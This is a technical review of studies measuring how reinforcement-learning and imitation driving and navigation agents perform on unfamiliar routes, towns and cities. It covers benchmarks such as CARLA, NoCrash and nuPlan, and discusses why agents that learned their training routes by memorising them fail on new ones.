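Counting all three kinds of collision, the RL agent hit something about every 240 metres in Town 1, or roughly three times per 770-metre route. But it avoided pedestrians better than the other two drivers in Town 2 and better than the imitation agent in Town 1, perhaps because it lost a lot of reward for hitting one.

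If the imitation agent's collisions came at a steady rate, it would complete about 61% of 770-metre routes in Town 1 without hitting anything, well below its 83% success rate. In Town 2, it would complete an estimated 18% without a collision, compared with a success rate of 38%.

Results from the later NoCrash benchmark, which counts a hard enough collision as failure, support this. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (Agarwal, Arora and Schneider, 2021) lists scores on both benchmarks for an agent trained with the same imitation method. In Town 1, its success rate is 83% under the 2017 rules and 60% in NoCrash's regular traffic. In Town 2, the rates are 38% and 27%. Traffic also differs between the benchmarks, so the stricter rule may not account for the whole difference.

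Scores in Town 2 were higher than they would have been on routes as long as those in Town 1. On empty streets in Town 2, the RL agent failed about 9.7 times per kilometre and had a 3% success rate. At that failure rate, its success rate would drop below 0.1% on routes of Town 1 length.

### A later RL agent on the same tasks

The 2017 scores are a poor guide to what RL agents can do now. Agarwal and colleagues trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They trained it for 16 million steps, not many more than in 2017, and it succeeded in every episode of all four tasks in both Town 1 and Town 2.

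The inputs were much easier to use than camera images. The simulator directly gave the agent its next five waypoints, spaced two metres apart, the distance and speed of any vehicle up to 15 metres ahead, and the state of the next traffic light. There were no pedestrians. A version that had to detect other vehicles from labelled bird's-eye images needed about twice as much training to reach a similar level, but succeeded in 95% of Town 1 episodes with traffic.

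The agent also did well when collisions counted as failures. In NoCrash's densest Town 1 traffic, the version with simulator inputs reached its goal in 95% of episodes, collided in just under 2% and timed out in about 3%.

It isn't clear whether any of the Town 1 test pairs were new to Agarwal and colleagues' agent. Each training episode used a randomly drawn start and destination, and they don't mention keeping any pairs back. This may not matter much, since waypoints every two metres make most of a new route familiar.

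### MindDrive's practice routes

For driving, *MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a side-by-side result. Its agent learned first by imitation from 950 recorded clips, then by RL in CARLA. The agent uses a small language model in two roles. The first is to choose a speed instruction, such as "slow down", and a path instruction, such as "change lane left". The second is to turn these instructions into a trajectory. RL adjusted only the choice of instructions.

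The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision, running a red light, missing a stop sign, or leaving the road or the route. Any of these faults ended the episode. Fu and colleagues trained the agent on 44 routes, then compared its results on those routes with those on the remaining ones.

| Routes | Success before RL (%) | Success after RL (%) | Driving score before RL | Driving score after RL |
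|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 44 used for RL | 29.55 | 38.64 | 75.40 | 80.69 |
| Remaining routes | 54.71 | 59.41 | 76.26 | 77.33 |

Success rose by 9.09 percentage points on the practice routes and by 4.70 points on the others, so about half of the benefit seems to have carried over. The numbers of routes are small, though, as the percentages match a rise from 13 to 17 successes on 44 practice routes and from 93 to 101 on 170 other routes.

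The two groups of routes also differed from the start. Fu and colleagues say they focused on routes that the agent had failed after imitation learning but could complete when it sampled different actions. This explains why the agent still does worse on its practice routes than on the others. Subtracting one success rate from the other would give a generalisation gap of −21 points. That gap reflects how they picked the routes and does not measure how well the agent generalises.

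Picking failed routes can also exaggerate the improvement. If an agent fails a route partly through bad luck, it will often do better on the next attempt without any training. The imitation-only agent completed 13 of the 44 routes in the comparison, so luck probably played some part.

The remaining routes weren't a clean test either. They appear to be the rest of Bench2Drive, the 220-route CARLA benchmark on which Fu and colleagues report their main results. If so, the agent practised on a fifth of its own test. They also used the benchmark to compare training settings, including how many rounds of RL to run:

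| Rounds of RL | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the benchmark (%) | 49.3 | 48.6 | 55.1 | 53.2 | 46.3 | 45.1 |

Fu and colleagues chose two rounds of RL, the setting with the highest score. The agent never practised on the remaining routes, but the researchers used those routes to help decide when to stop training, so the 4.70-point gain is probably somewhat inflated. After four or five rounds, the agent did worse than it had with no RL. The researchers think it had begun to forget what it learned by imitation.

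They don't report collision or off-road rates for the two groups. However, many routes have a driving score of exactly 60 or 70, the scores CARLA's older formula gives for finishing with one vehicle collision or one red-light violation. Most of the failures may therefore be routes that the agent finished, but with an infraction.

### A robot that had learned its room

The largest measured drop in performance comes from a simulated robot in a room six metres across. Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina (2023), in *Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning*, trained three agents there for 25,000 episodes each and tested the two that had learned best. The agents received depth images, which record the distance to each visible point, plus the distance and direction to the goal. Each episode paired one of five starts with one of six goals, so the agents had at most 30 pairs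 to learn.

Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues tested two agents that differed only in their rewards. One lost a little reward at every step, which encouraged it to hurry, and the other could earn reward along the way. The researchers ran 1,000 test episodes in the same room with the familiar starts and goals, and again after shifting them.

| RL agent | Reached the goal, familiar positions (%) | Reached the goal, shifted positions (%) | Gap (points) | Average steps, familiar / shifted |
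|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | 96.9 | 35.5 | 61.4 | 79 / 200 |
| Positive reward | 67.9 | 22.6 | 45.3 | 173 / 228 |

The room, obstacles and robot were the same, but with shifted positions the agents were often still wandering when they reached the limit of 250 steps per episode. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to recognise the paths by sight and were ignoring the distance and direction to the goal. With only 30 start-and-goal pairs, that would work well enough in training.

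The researchers switched off collision detection in both tests so that a robot could continue after touching an obstacle. Even the 96.9% may therefore include runs with contact.

They did measure collisions in a related experiment, in which RL agents only had to avoid obstacles and had no goal. By the end of training, the best agent collided in fewer than 20% of episodes. From new starting points in the same room, it collided in 42%. The new starts were deliberately close to obstacles, which made the test harder, but the test episodes were a quarter as long and the robot could get closer to an obstacle before a collision was recorded, which made it easier.

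### New addresses in familiar streets

In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger experiment using photographs of real streets. They connected Google Street View images, about ten metres apart, into networks covering parts of New York, London and Paris. Their RL agent saw one small image at a time and could turn or jump forward to the next viewpoint. Each time it came within 100 metres of its destination, it received a reward proportional to the length of the shortest route there, and then a new destination.

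They withheld a quarter of the possible destinations, in square blocks of three sizes. During training, the agent could travel through these blocks but was never given a destination in them, so only the destinations were new at test time. After a billion training steps, they froze the policy and tested it on the withheld destinations.

| Size of withheld blocks | Reward on training goals | Reward on new goals | New goals missed (%) |
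|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 km × 0.25 km | 655 | 567 | 11 |
| 0.5 km × 0.5 km | 637 | 293 | 20 |
| 1 km × 1 km | 623 | 164 | 38 |

Reward fell by 13% with the smallest blocks of new destinations and by 74% with the largest. Every new destination in a small block is close to one the agent has practised, whereas one in the middle of a large block may be half a kilometre from the nearest practised destination.

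The agent still covered the first half of the distance to a new goal in a similar number of steps whatever the block size, but it had trouble with the final approach. Mirowski and colleagues attribute this to the way they described the goals. They gave the agent a list of numbers showing how close the goal was to each of a set of fixed landmarks, rather than the goal's coordinates. A large withheld block could contain several landmarks, so a goal inside it produced a combination of numbers that the agent had never had to interpret.

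*The StreetLearn Environment and Dataset* (2019), a follow-up, supports this explanation. An agent with the same design missed none of the new goals in half-kilometre blocks and 2% in one-kilometre blocks. Its rewards were 724 and 605, compared with 719 for an agent tested on its training goals. The follow-up agents apparently received each goal as a latitude and longitude, so a new goal was a value between familiar ones. A network can handle that more easily than an unfamiliar combination of landmarks.

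An ordinary training score would hardly have revealed this difference. In one part of Manhattan, with no goals withheld, an agent given coordinates scored 721 and an agent given landmarks scored 700. The researchers didn't compare the two formats directly on withheld goals, so other changes between the two experiments may have contributed to the difference.

### New pairs in larger buildings

New start-and-goal pairs are harder in larger buildings, even for an agent trained to copy the shortest routes. In *Learning Your Way Without Map or Compass*, Watkins-Valls, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a robot in 3D scans of five real buildings. The robot learned by imitating thousands of shortest routes in each building, which a path-finding program generated. In the test, it received eight pictures taken at its destination and had to get within half a metre without a collision. It had no map and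 no information about its position. The robot attempted 400 pairs per building, and none of the starts or goals had appeared in training.

| Rooms | Floor area (m²) | Success on new pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66 | 98.75 |
| 10 | 89 | 92.25 |
| 14 | 220 | 91.50 |
| 31 | 1,031 | 66.25 |
| 40 | 786 | 57.50 |

Longer routes only partly explain the robot's lower scores in large buildings. An average training route took 41 steps in the smallest building and 332 in the one with 40 rooms, but the robot also failed about five times as often per step in the 40-room building. Watkins-Valls and colleagues kept the amount of training data roughly equal across buildings, so it covered the larger ones more thinly. They expect that more example routes would raise the scores there.

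On average across the five buildings, the imitation agent succeeded on 81% of new pairs. An RL agent trained with PPO succeeded on 66.5%, although it was given the goal's position relative to its own. Another RL agent, which used an earlier method for finding a target from a picture, succeeded on 37%, mostly when the target was in the room where the agent started.

That earlier method had a reputation for handling new targets, but according to Watkins-Valls and colleagues, its developers had tested it on ten new targets that were each only a few steps from one used in training. The Watkins-Valls comparison doesn't include scores on the training pairs, so it can't show how much any agent's performance dropped on new pairs.

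### How large is the gap?

The drop in performance from familiar to new goals can be close to zero or more than 60 points. Among the RL agents with scores for both, the street agent in the 2019 follow-up did almost as well on new goals with half-kilometre blocks, while the better room robot succeeded nearly two-thirds less often. The street agent had practised with thousands of destinations over a billion steps, while the room robot had practised with six over fewer than 9 million steps. The format of the goal seems to matter too, but no experiment here separates its effect from that of practice.

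Neither agent drove a car. For cars, the gap is probably small when an agent has practised many pairs across the whole map and follows closely spaced waypoints, as Agarwal and colleagues' agent did. None of these studies shows this directly, because none compares practised and withheld driving pairs of equal difficulty.

There is even less evidence about how new pairs affect safety. The street agent could only jump between photographs, so it couldn't collide with anything or leave the road. None of the studies reports an out-of-bound rate for both familiar and new pairs. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a suitable measure for robots, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its target without any collision. This would be easy to report for both familiar and new pairs.

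Some tests of new starts are also too small or too closely tied to training. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) plots ten runs of an RL agent from randomly chosen starts, all of which reach the goal. Even if those runs were a fair sample, an agent that succeeds only 75% of the time would have about a 1 in 18 chance of reaching the goal in all ten. The researchers also counted training as successful once the agent could reach the goal from ten fixed test starts, so success from those starts isn't evidence about new ones.

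## What goes wrong in a town or city the agent has never driven in?

In the 2017 CARLA tests, the imitation agent succeeded less than half as often on empty streets in the new town as in the training town, but that figure doesn't show how it failed. Some cars may have stood still while others pushed against a wall for minutes, and engineers would fix those problems differently. Later tests recorded how each drive ended.

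### When a collision ends the drive

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced the NoCrash rule, which ends an episode at a hard collision because infraction counts become unreliable when a drive continues after a fault. For example, if a car leaves the road and then crashes, it isn't clear whether to count one infraction or two. The next episode starts with the car back in a safe position, much as a safety driver would return a real car to safety after taking over. In each town, agents drive the same 25 routes at three levels of traffic, so the effect of traffic is easy to separate from the effect of the route.

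Codevilla and colleagues also built an imitation agent, CILRS, which receives a camera image, its own speed and turn commands. Its largest training set was 100 hours of driving in Town 1 by an expert program that could read the position of every car and pedestrian from the simulator. Agarwal and colleagues later compared CILRS with their own RL agent by listing how the episodes ended. Their table puts pedestrians and static objects in one column, but the two can be separated using the 2019 results. The figures below are percentages of episodes in weather the agents had trained in.

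| Agent | Traffic | Town | Success | Hit a pedestrian | Hit a vehicle | Hit a static object | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS (imitation) | None | 1 | 96.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| CILRS (imitation) | None | 2 | 72.33 | 0 | 0 | 20.00 | 7.67 |
| CILRS (imitation) | Regular | 1 | 87.33 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| CILRS (imitation) | Regular | 2 | 49.00 | 4.33 | 12.67 | 23.67 | 10.33 |
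| CILRS (imitation) | Dense | 1 | 41.67 | 22.33 | 20.67 | 12.33 | 3.00 |
| CILRS (imitation) | Dense | 2 | 21.00 | 12.33 | 35.00 | 22.67 | 9.00 |
| RL agent | None | 1 and 2 | 100 | no pedestrians | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL agent | Regular | 1 | 98.40 | no pedestrians | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| RL agent | Regular | 2 | 98.16 | no pedestrians | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| RL agent | Dense | 1 | 95.38 | no pedestrians | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.77 |
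| RL agent | Dense | 2 | 91.20 | no pedestrians | 3.73 | 1.87 | 3.20 |

On empty streets, the success rate of CILRS fell from 96.33% in Town 1 to 72.33% in Town 2. Collisions with static objects, such as buildings and trees, rose from 1.33% to 20%, which accounts for nearly 19 of the 24 points lost. A car that stays in its lane on an empty street has nothing to hit, so most of the cars that hit static objects had probably left the road first. NoCrash has no category for leaving the road, so this can't be confirmed from the table. A car that mounted the pavement and returned to the road without hitting anything could still succeed.

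The increase is larger when measured per kilometre, because routes in Town 2 are shorter. If the NoCrash routes are about as long as the 2017 routes they come from, the total number of failures per kilometre rose more than fifteenfold.

Three older agents had the same problem, but worse. One learned purely by imitation, one also learned from labelled images, and one combined a trained image network with conventional controllers. On empty streets, they hit static objects in 9% to 12% of episodes in Town 1 and 45% to 57% in Town 2.

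In regular traffic, CILRS's static collisions again rose by 20 points between the towns, while vehicle collisions rose by about 9 points and timeouts by about 7. In dense traffic, hitting another vehicle became the most common failure. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 22% to 12%, but CILRS probably hadn't become any better at avoiding people. A drive has less time to encounter pedestrians if it hits something else first or if the route is shorter.

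Running a red light doesn't end a NoCrash episode, so it doesn't show up in these figures. On empty streets, the 100-hour version of CILRS crossed traffic lights on red 27% of the time in Town 1 and 78% in Town 2 with new weather. Many of its successful drives must have included a violation that would be dangerous in traffic.

The kind of failure also depended on how much data CILRS had learned from. In Town 2 with new weather and empty streets, a version trained on 10 hours of driving succeeded in 91% of episodes. The 100-hour version succeeded in 55%, timed out in 42% and hit static objects in fewer than 3%. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. A stopped car in the training recordings usually stays stopped, so the agent learns to stay still once it has stopped. They also compared two versions that differed only in the random seed used for training. In dense traffic, one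 hit other vehicles more often and the other timed out more often. The mix of failures from a single training run may therefore reflect that run as much as the town.

### An RL agent with data from the simulator

In the new town, the RL agent lost only about 4 points in dense traffic, from 95.38% to 91.20%, and none on empty streets. Most of the loss came from collisions with vehicles, which rose from 0.62% to 3.73%. Those percentages match 2 collisions in 325 episodes and 14 in 375, so the increase is probably more than chance. But the agent drove the same routes many times, so one difficult junction could account for much of the increase.

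The reward that Agarwal and colleagues used helps to explain why the agent so rarely hit static objects:

r = u − d − 250 · (u + 1) · I

Here u is the car's speed, d is its distance from the planned path, and I is 1 if it hits something or runs a red light and 0 otherwise. Drifting from the path reduces the reward at every step, well before the car reaches a wall. Leaving the lane also ended the training episode. CILRS had no such signal, since it only learned to reproduce the expert's controls.

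The RL agent also had a much easier task. It got its information directly from the simulator, so unfamiliar buildings and road surfaces couldn't mislead it. It met no pedestrians, and hitting them was the most common failure for CILRS in Town 1's dense traffic. The two agents also drove in different versions of CARLA, because Agarwal and colleagues took the CILRS results from the 2019 work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that RL copes better with new towns than imitation does.

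### How the gap varies between agents and towns

A cleaner comparison keeps the observations, the network and the amount of training the same. Khanzada and Kwon (2025) did this in *InDRiVE* with three RL agents that practised in Town 1 for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours, with rewards for exploring but none for driving well.

Each agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. In the agent called InDRiVE, eight smaller networks also predict the next state, which the world model describes with 1,024 numbers. The reward is the average disagreement between them:

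r = (1/1024) · Σᵢ Varₖ(sₖ,ᵢ)

In this formula, sₖ,ᵢ is the prediction of network k for number i, and Varₖ is the variance across the eight networks. Their predictions differ most in situations with little training data, so the agent gains by seeking those out. Crashing or crossing a lane marking ended the episode, so the agent had to stay in its lane to keep reaching new situations. This is probably how it learned to drive.

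The other two agents used older exploration rewards. ICM rewards the agent for the error in one prediction of the next state. RND trains a network to match the output of a second, randomly initialised network and rewards the agent for the error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar inputs.

Khanzada and Kwon then froze all three policies and tested them on four fixed routes in each town, one straight and three with turns. They also tested versions trained for another 10,000 steps, this time with a reward for following the lane on the Town 1 routes. They compared these policies with DreamerV3, an RL agent that has the same kind of world model but was trained on the lane-following reward from the start.

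| Agent | Exploration only: Town 1 / Town 2 (%) | Gap (points) | With lane-following reward: Town 1 / Town 2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InDRiVE | 75.65 / 73.20 | 2.45 | 97.59 / 93.67 | 3.92 |
| ICM | 62.58 / 48.61 | 13.97 | 81.72 / 79.59 | 2.13 |
| RND | 68.58 / 55.83 | 12.75 | 95.71 / 94.98 | 0.73 |
| DreamerV3 | not tested | not tested | 100.00 / 89.01 | 10.99 |

With exploration alone, InDRiVE had by far the smallest gap between the towns, but it failed about a quarter of the time in both. DreamerV3 never failed on the Town 1 routes but failed about one time in nine in Town 2. The three agents that had explored first lost less than DreamerV3, which suggests that varied experience helped. The ranking changed when the extra training used a reward with a heavier collision penalty. InDRiVE then had a gap of 1.65 points, DreamerV3 3.74, RND 4.85 and ICM 7.92.

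These agents had no goal and no turn instructions. The researchers placed the car at the start of a route and checked whether it reached the end. The scores measure how well an agent kept to the lane and got through junctions, not whether it would find its way through a new town. Khanzada and Kwon don't break the failures down by type.

In *CORAL* (2026), a lidar-based RL agent trained in CARLA's Town 5 and then drove in seven unseen towns. Town 4 was the hardest, where the agent succeeded in 68% of episodes and collided in 25%. Town 7 was next, with success in 78% of episodes and collisions in 22%.

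The agent didn't always fail most in the towns where it strayed from its route most often. It succeeded 94% of the time in Town 3, which had the third-highest off-route rate (1.65%), but only 83% of the time in Town 2, where the off-route rate was 0.31%. In Town 7, the success and collision rates add up to 100% even though the off-route rate is 2.11%, so leaving the route evidently isn't a separate way for an episode to end. A car can also be off its route while still on the road, if it's on the wrong street.

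The agents tested in *DriveVLM-RL* trained in Town 2 and did far worse in four other towns. The RL agent the paper is named after averaged 5.8% success there, down from 57% on new routes in Town 2. Two other RL agents, VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO, averaged 6.8% and 14.3%. DriveVLM-RL's collisions were probably milder, since it was moving at an average of 4.9 km/h when it hit something, against about 11 km/h for the other two.

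Nobody has tested why CORAL transfers so much better. All the experiments that removed parts of its design took place in Town 5, and its sensors, rewards and test routes also differ from those in *DriveVLM-RL*.

### From Boston to Singapore

Cities differ in lane widths, junction designs and driving habits. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used nuPlan's maps and traffic recordings to transfer driving policies between Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, where people drive on the left. They trained a policy by imitation on 3,200 nine-second scenes from one city, then tested it in GPUDrive on 800 scenes from another. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles and road lines instead of camera images.

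They then adapted the policy with a method called NOMAD, which needs no recordings of human driving in the new city. It works in four steps:

1. A program places cars at random on the lanes of the new city's map, using rough figures for speed limits and traffic density.
2. The program gives each moving car a goal further along the road network. Eight random scenes for each of the 3,200 map sections make 25,600 training scenes.
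3. Copies of the imitation policy drive all the cars. Each one earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road, the same weights that Cornelisse and colleagues used.
4. PPO, the RL algorithm, updates the shared policy over a billion steps, but with a penalty for abandoning its original habits.

The training maximises:

PPO objective − 0.08 · D(original policy ‖ new policy)

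D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In this form, it grows quickly when the new policy stops choosing actions that the original policy chose often. Self-play in Singapore without the penalty or any imitation beforehand reached 99% success, but the driving looked less human.

The table shows the percentage of episodes that failed and what happened in them.

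| Policy | Test city | Failed | Off the road only | Collision only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston imitation | Singapore | 57.7 | 33.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 20.5 |
| Boston imitation, then self-play on Singapore's map | Singapore | 7.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| Singapore imitation | Boston | 63.3 | 18.8 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 33.3 |
| Singapore imitation, then self-play on Boston's map | Boston | 13.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 9.7 |

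In Singapore, the Boston policy failed in 57.7% of episodes. It failed and left the road in 36.0% of all episodes, and it collided in only 3.9%. Both figures include the 2.7% of episodes in which it did both. In one scene, the lane was narrower than those in Boston, and two cars drifted off it within two and a half seconds. In another, two cars each moved to their right and met head-on.

The change of city doesn't explain most of these failures. The same policy had a success rate of only 55.77% in Boston, where it had trained, and its rate in Singapore was about 13.5 points lower. Wang and colleagues don't break down the Boston failures by type, so it isn't clear how many of the road departures in Singapore were due to the new city. The car also had to reach the goal almost exactly to succeed. When they replayed human drivers' movements, rounded to the steps that the policy can take, the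 car reached the goal in only 88% of Singapore scenes, so some of the failures in the last column may be near misses.

Self-play on the Singapore map cut total failures to 7.7% and failures that involved leaving the road to 0.9%. Most of the remaining failures were timeouts. Some cars waited too long behind vehicles parked at the kerb, which rarely appeared in the training scenes because the maps don't mark them.

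A car succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of its goal in nine seconds, even if it hits something or leaves the road, because neither event ends the episode. The table counts collisions and cars leaving the road only in failed episodes, so it doesn't show that 92.3% of drives were free of both, or that only 0.7% included a collision.

After self-play, Singapore is also no longer an unseen city. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from one district, so the agent had practised on the same roads it was tested on, although with different traffic. This practice seems to have been what mattered, because when Wang and colleagues ran self-play on recorded scenes in Boston instead, the policy improved in Singapore but scored well below the one that had practised on Singapore's map.

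Copies of the same policy drove every moving car in the main test, which might make collisions easier to avoid. Pairing policies from different training runs made almost no difference. Replacing the other cars with recorded human traffic, which doesn't react, lowered the success rate, but the adapted policy still beat the original by a wide margin. The researchers also used the test scenes to choose the best versions of the policy, so those versions might have scored well by luck. On 800 fresh scenes, success rates were close to those on the original scenes.

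### Crowded streets in Germany

A new city can also make an agent too cautious. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five driving programs on recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The learned programs had been trained on nuPlan's scenes from the United States and Singapore. The new scenes contain many more pedestrians and cyclists.

Drones made these recordings, which avoids a flaw in tests like the Boston and Singapore ones. A recording made from a car misses people who were hidden behind other vehicles. If an agent leaves the recorded path, it can drive through the spot where a hidden pedestrian stood without the simulator registering a collision.

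CaRL, from Jaeger and colleagues, was the only one of the five agents trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows results with all other road users replayed from the recordings. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress, comfort and rule-following. The last three columns cover all 1,182 scenes in the new cities.

| Program | How it learned | Score, nuPlan cities | Score, new cities | No at-fault collision (%) | Drivable-area score (%) | At least 20% of the human driver's progress (%) |
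|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | RL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89.3 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 66.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 63.3 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 52.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86.0 | 98.8 | 52.4 |

Four of the five programs scored within four points of each other in familiar cities but were up to 36 points apart in new ones. Much of that gap arose because some programs often drove too short a distance. PLUTO and PlanTF covered less than a fifth of the human driver's distance in almost half of the scenes, compared with about 9% of scenes for CaRL.

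CaRL and the rule-based PDM-Closed were each at fault in a collision in about 11% of scenes. But CaRL covered 83% of the human driver's distance on average, compared with 50% for PDM-Closed, so it had roughly 40% fewer at-fault collisions per mile.

The result changes when the neighbouring vehicles can react, following simple car-following rules. CaRL had at-fault collisions in 15.6% of these scenes, compared with 9.9% for PDM-Closed, but still had the highest overall score, at 70.3. The Diffusion Planner did worst on safety, with collisions in 28% of scenes and a drivable-area score of 89.8%.

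The high drivable-area scores are partly due to a looser rule. nuPlan normally allows a car to go 0.3 metres outside the drivable area, and Canevaro and colleagues raised this to 3 metres. They also relaxed the limits on driving direction, braking and closeness to other road users. This was reasonable, because the human drivers in the recordings scored only about 65 under the usual limits, since people on these streets often swing wide to let others pass. But 3 metres is nearly the width of a lane, so a car could score 99.7% and still frequently leave the drivable area by smaller distances.

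CaRL's lead also calls for some caution, because its training reward closely matches the benchmark's scoring and a single agent can't represent RL as a whole. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that trial and error helped because it exposed CaRL to its own mistakes and forced it to recover from them. They found some support for this when they added random errors to the steering and acceleration. In familiar cities, the strongest errors lasting about half a second cut the Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 52.9, but CaRL's only from 93.9 to 87.1. In new cities, the same errors cut CaRL's score from 72.6 to 68.6. For both agents, moving to new cities lowered the score more than these errors did in familiar ones.

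### Why the failures differ

Collisions are more common where traffic is denser. The median Singapore test scene has only three vehicles, so a car that drifts across the road there often encounters no other vehicle. Boston has about 1.8 times as many vehicles per kilometre of lane, based on the averages Wang and colleagues used to generate scenes. The unadapted policy had a failure involving a collision in 11.2% of episodes in Boston, compared with 3.9% in Singapore. However, the policies tested in the two cities had learned from different cities, so density may not be the whole explanation.

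Heavy traffic can make one town harder than another, whether or not the driver knows the town. CARLA's built-in autopilot follows hand-written rules and was not trained in Town 1 or Town 2. In the NoCrash results that Agarwal and colleagues list, its success rate in dense traffic is 86% in Town 1 and 60% in Town 2. Part of the drop in learned agents' success rates in Town 2's dense traffic must therefore come from the town itself rather than its unfamiliarity.

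The shape of the roads matters most for whether a car stays on them. The side of the road people drive on explains little of the Boston policy's failures in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore maps so that traffic kept to the right, the policy's success rate rose only from 42.25% to 43.96%. Self-play also brought similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the same side. The remaining possible causes are lane widths, junction layouts and traffic patterns, but no experiment here separates their effects.

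In CARLA, researchers can change only the town layout. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained RL agents in Towns 5 and 6 and tested them in Towns 3 and 4 with the same weather and traffic settings. They added training signals that discouraged the agent from relying on features specific to one town, and success rates rose in both new towns. This suggests that some of the drop in performance in new towns comes from learned behavior tied to particular layouts.

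Some of the differences come from the scoring. Suppose a car drifts across a lane marking, runs half a metre beyond the edge of the road and steers back without hitting anything. In the *InDRiVE* tests, the drive fails when the car crosses the lane marking. In NoCrash, it can still succeed. In GPUDrive, as Wang and colleagues used it, the car counts as having left the road, but if it goes on to reach its goal, the failure table omits the event. In *Shift & Drift*, half a metre is within the limit. CILRS could have left the road as often as the Boston policy did, and NoCrash would have recorded only the times it hit something.

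What the agent observes is the hardest factor to isolate. Driving from a camera doesn't make static collisions like CILRS's inevitable, even though the RL agent with simulator data had none on empty streets. Agarwal and colleagues also list NoCrash results for the camera-driven RL agent from *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*. On empty streets, it succeeded in 100% of episodes in Town 1 and 99% in Town 2. In dense traffic, its success rate fell 28 points, from 70% in Town 1 to 42% in Town 2, but the autopilot, which doesn't need a camera, lost 26 points on the same task.

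## Why does an agent that has mastered its training routes fail on others?

Most tests so far show how agents fail on new routes, but few can identify the cause. Doing so requires changing one factor while keeping the rest fixed, and researchers have mostly done that in small mazes or with agents trained by imitation. There is good evidence that the problems described below can cause failures, but it is much less certain that they are the main reasons RL drivers fail.

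### Memorised actions earn full reward

Training on N routes adjusts the policy to increase its average total reward R on those routes:

training objective = (1/N) · Σᵢ R(policy, route i)

Engineers want a high average reward over every route the agent might drive, but the training objective includes only the training routes. On a training route from A1 to B3 in an imaginary town with empty streets, an agent that follows the lane markings and obeys the turn commands earns the full reward. An agent that has in effect memorised "turn right at the first junction and left at the second" also earns the full reward. Since the reward doesn't favour either, which one training produces depends on the network, the observations and the number of training routes.

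Maze experiments show how far an agent can get by memorising. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) trained an RL agent to find a goal in 3D mazes using camera images. The agent had 1,200 steps to reach the same goal as often as possible, and the simulator moved it back to a starting point each time it arrived. An agent that learns the layout as it explores should take less time to return to the goal than it took to find it at first.

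When the maze and goal never changed, the agent took close to the shortest path, even from random starts. When the goal moved between episodes, the agent still tended to reach it faster on return visits than on the first, but no longer by the shortest path. Agents trained on up to 1,000 mazes and tested on 100 new ones showed no sign of using what they had seen to get back to the goal faster. The same was true in ten mazes from the training set, so unfamiliar mazes can't be the whole explanation. The agents had apparently never learned to use a layout they had just explored, a skill that wasn't needed to follow near-perfect paths in a single maze.

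Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, found memorised driving in an agent trained to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert program for CARLA. Instead of camera images, the simulator gives the agent, also called PlanT 2.0, the exact position, size and heading of nearby objects and a simple map of the road. The agent planned a correct lane change when its car started at a moderate distance from a construction site. When the researchers moved the car closer, the agent couldn't plan a sharper lane change, and its planned path hit the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lanes in almost the same way every time, so the training recordings contained very few alternatives.

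The agent also drove worse in a town it had not trained in. On long routes in CARLA's Town 13, the agent trained with data from that town scored 28.6 on a version of the driving score that corrects for route length. When trained without any Town 13 data, the agent scored 13.4. Part of that drop may come from less varied training data, because Town 13 had supplied almost 40% of the original recordings and the researchers replaced them with repeated recordings from other towns.

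### Clues that identify the route

An agent can use a memorised action only if its inputs reveal where it is. On the three training routes in the imaginary town, a car that enters junction B2 from the west always drives straight on. If the agent receives map coordinates, it can learn "straight on at B2" and ignore the turn command there. On the held-out route from B1 to C3, the planner commands a right turn at B2, but this agent still drives straight on. An agent with a camera could recognise the junction by a distinctive shop front instead of coordinates.

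In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) produced this kind of failure on purpose. Their RL agent starts at one end of a small maze, where it sees a green or purple signal, and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. It can remember the signal, and it always knows its location. After training with PPO, it takes one path when the signal is green and another when it is purple. Once the agent is on either path, its location reveals the colour, so the policy no longer needs the signal.

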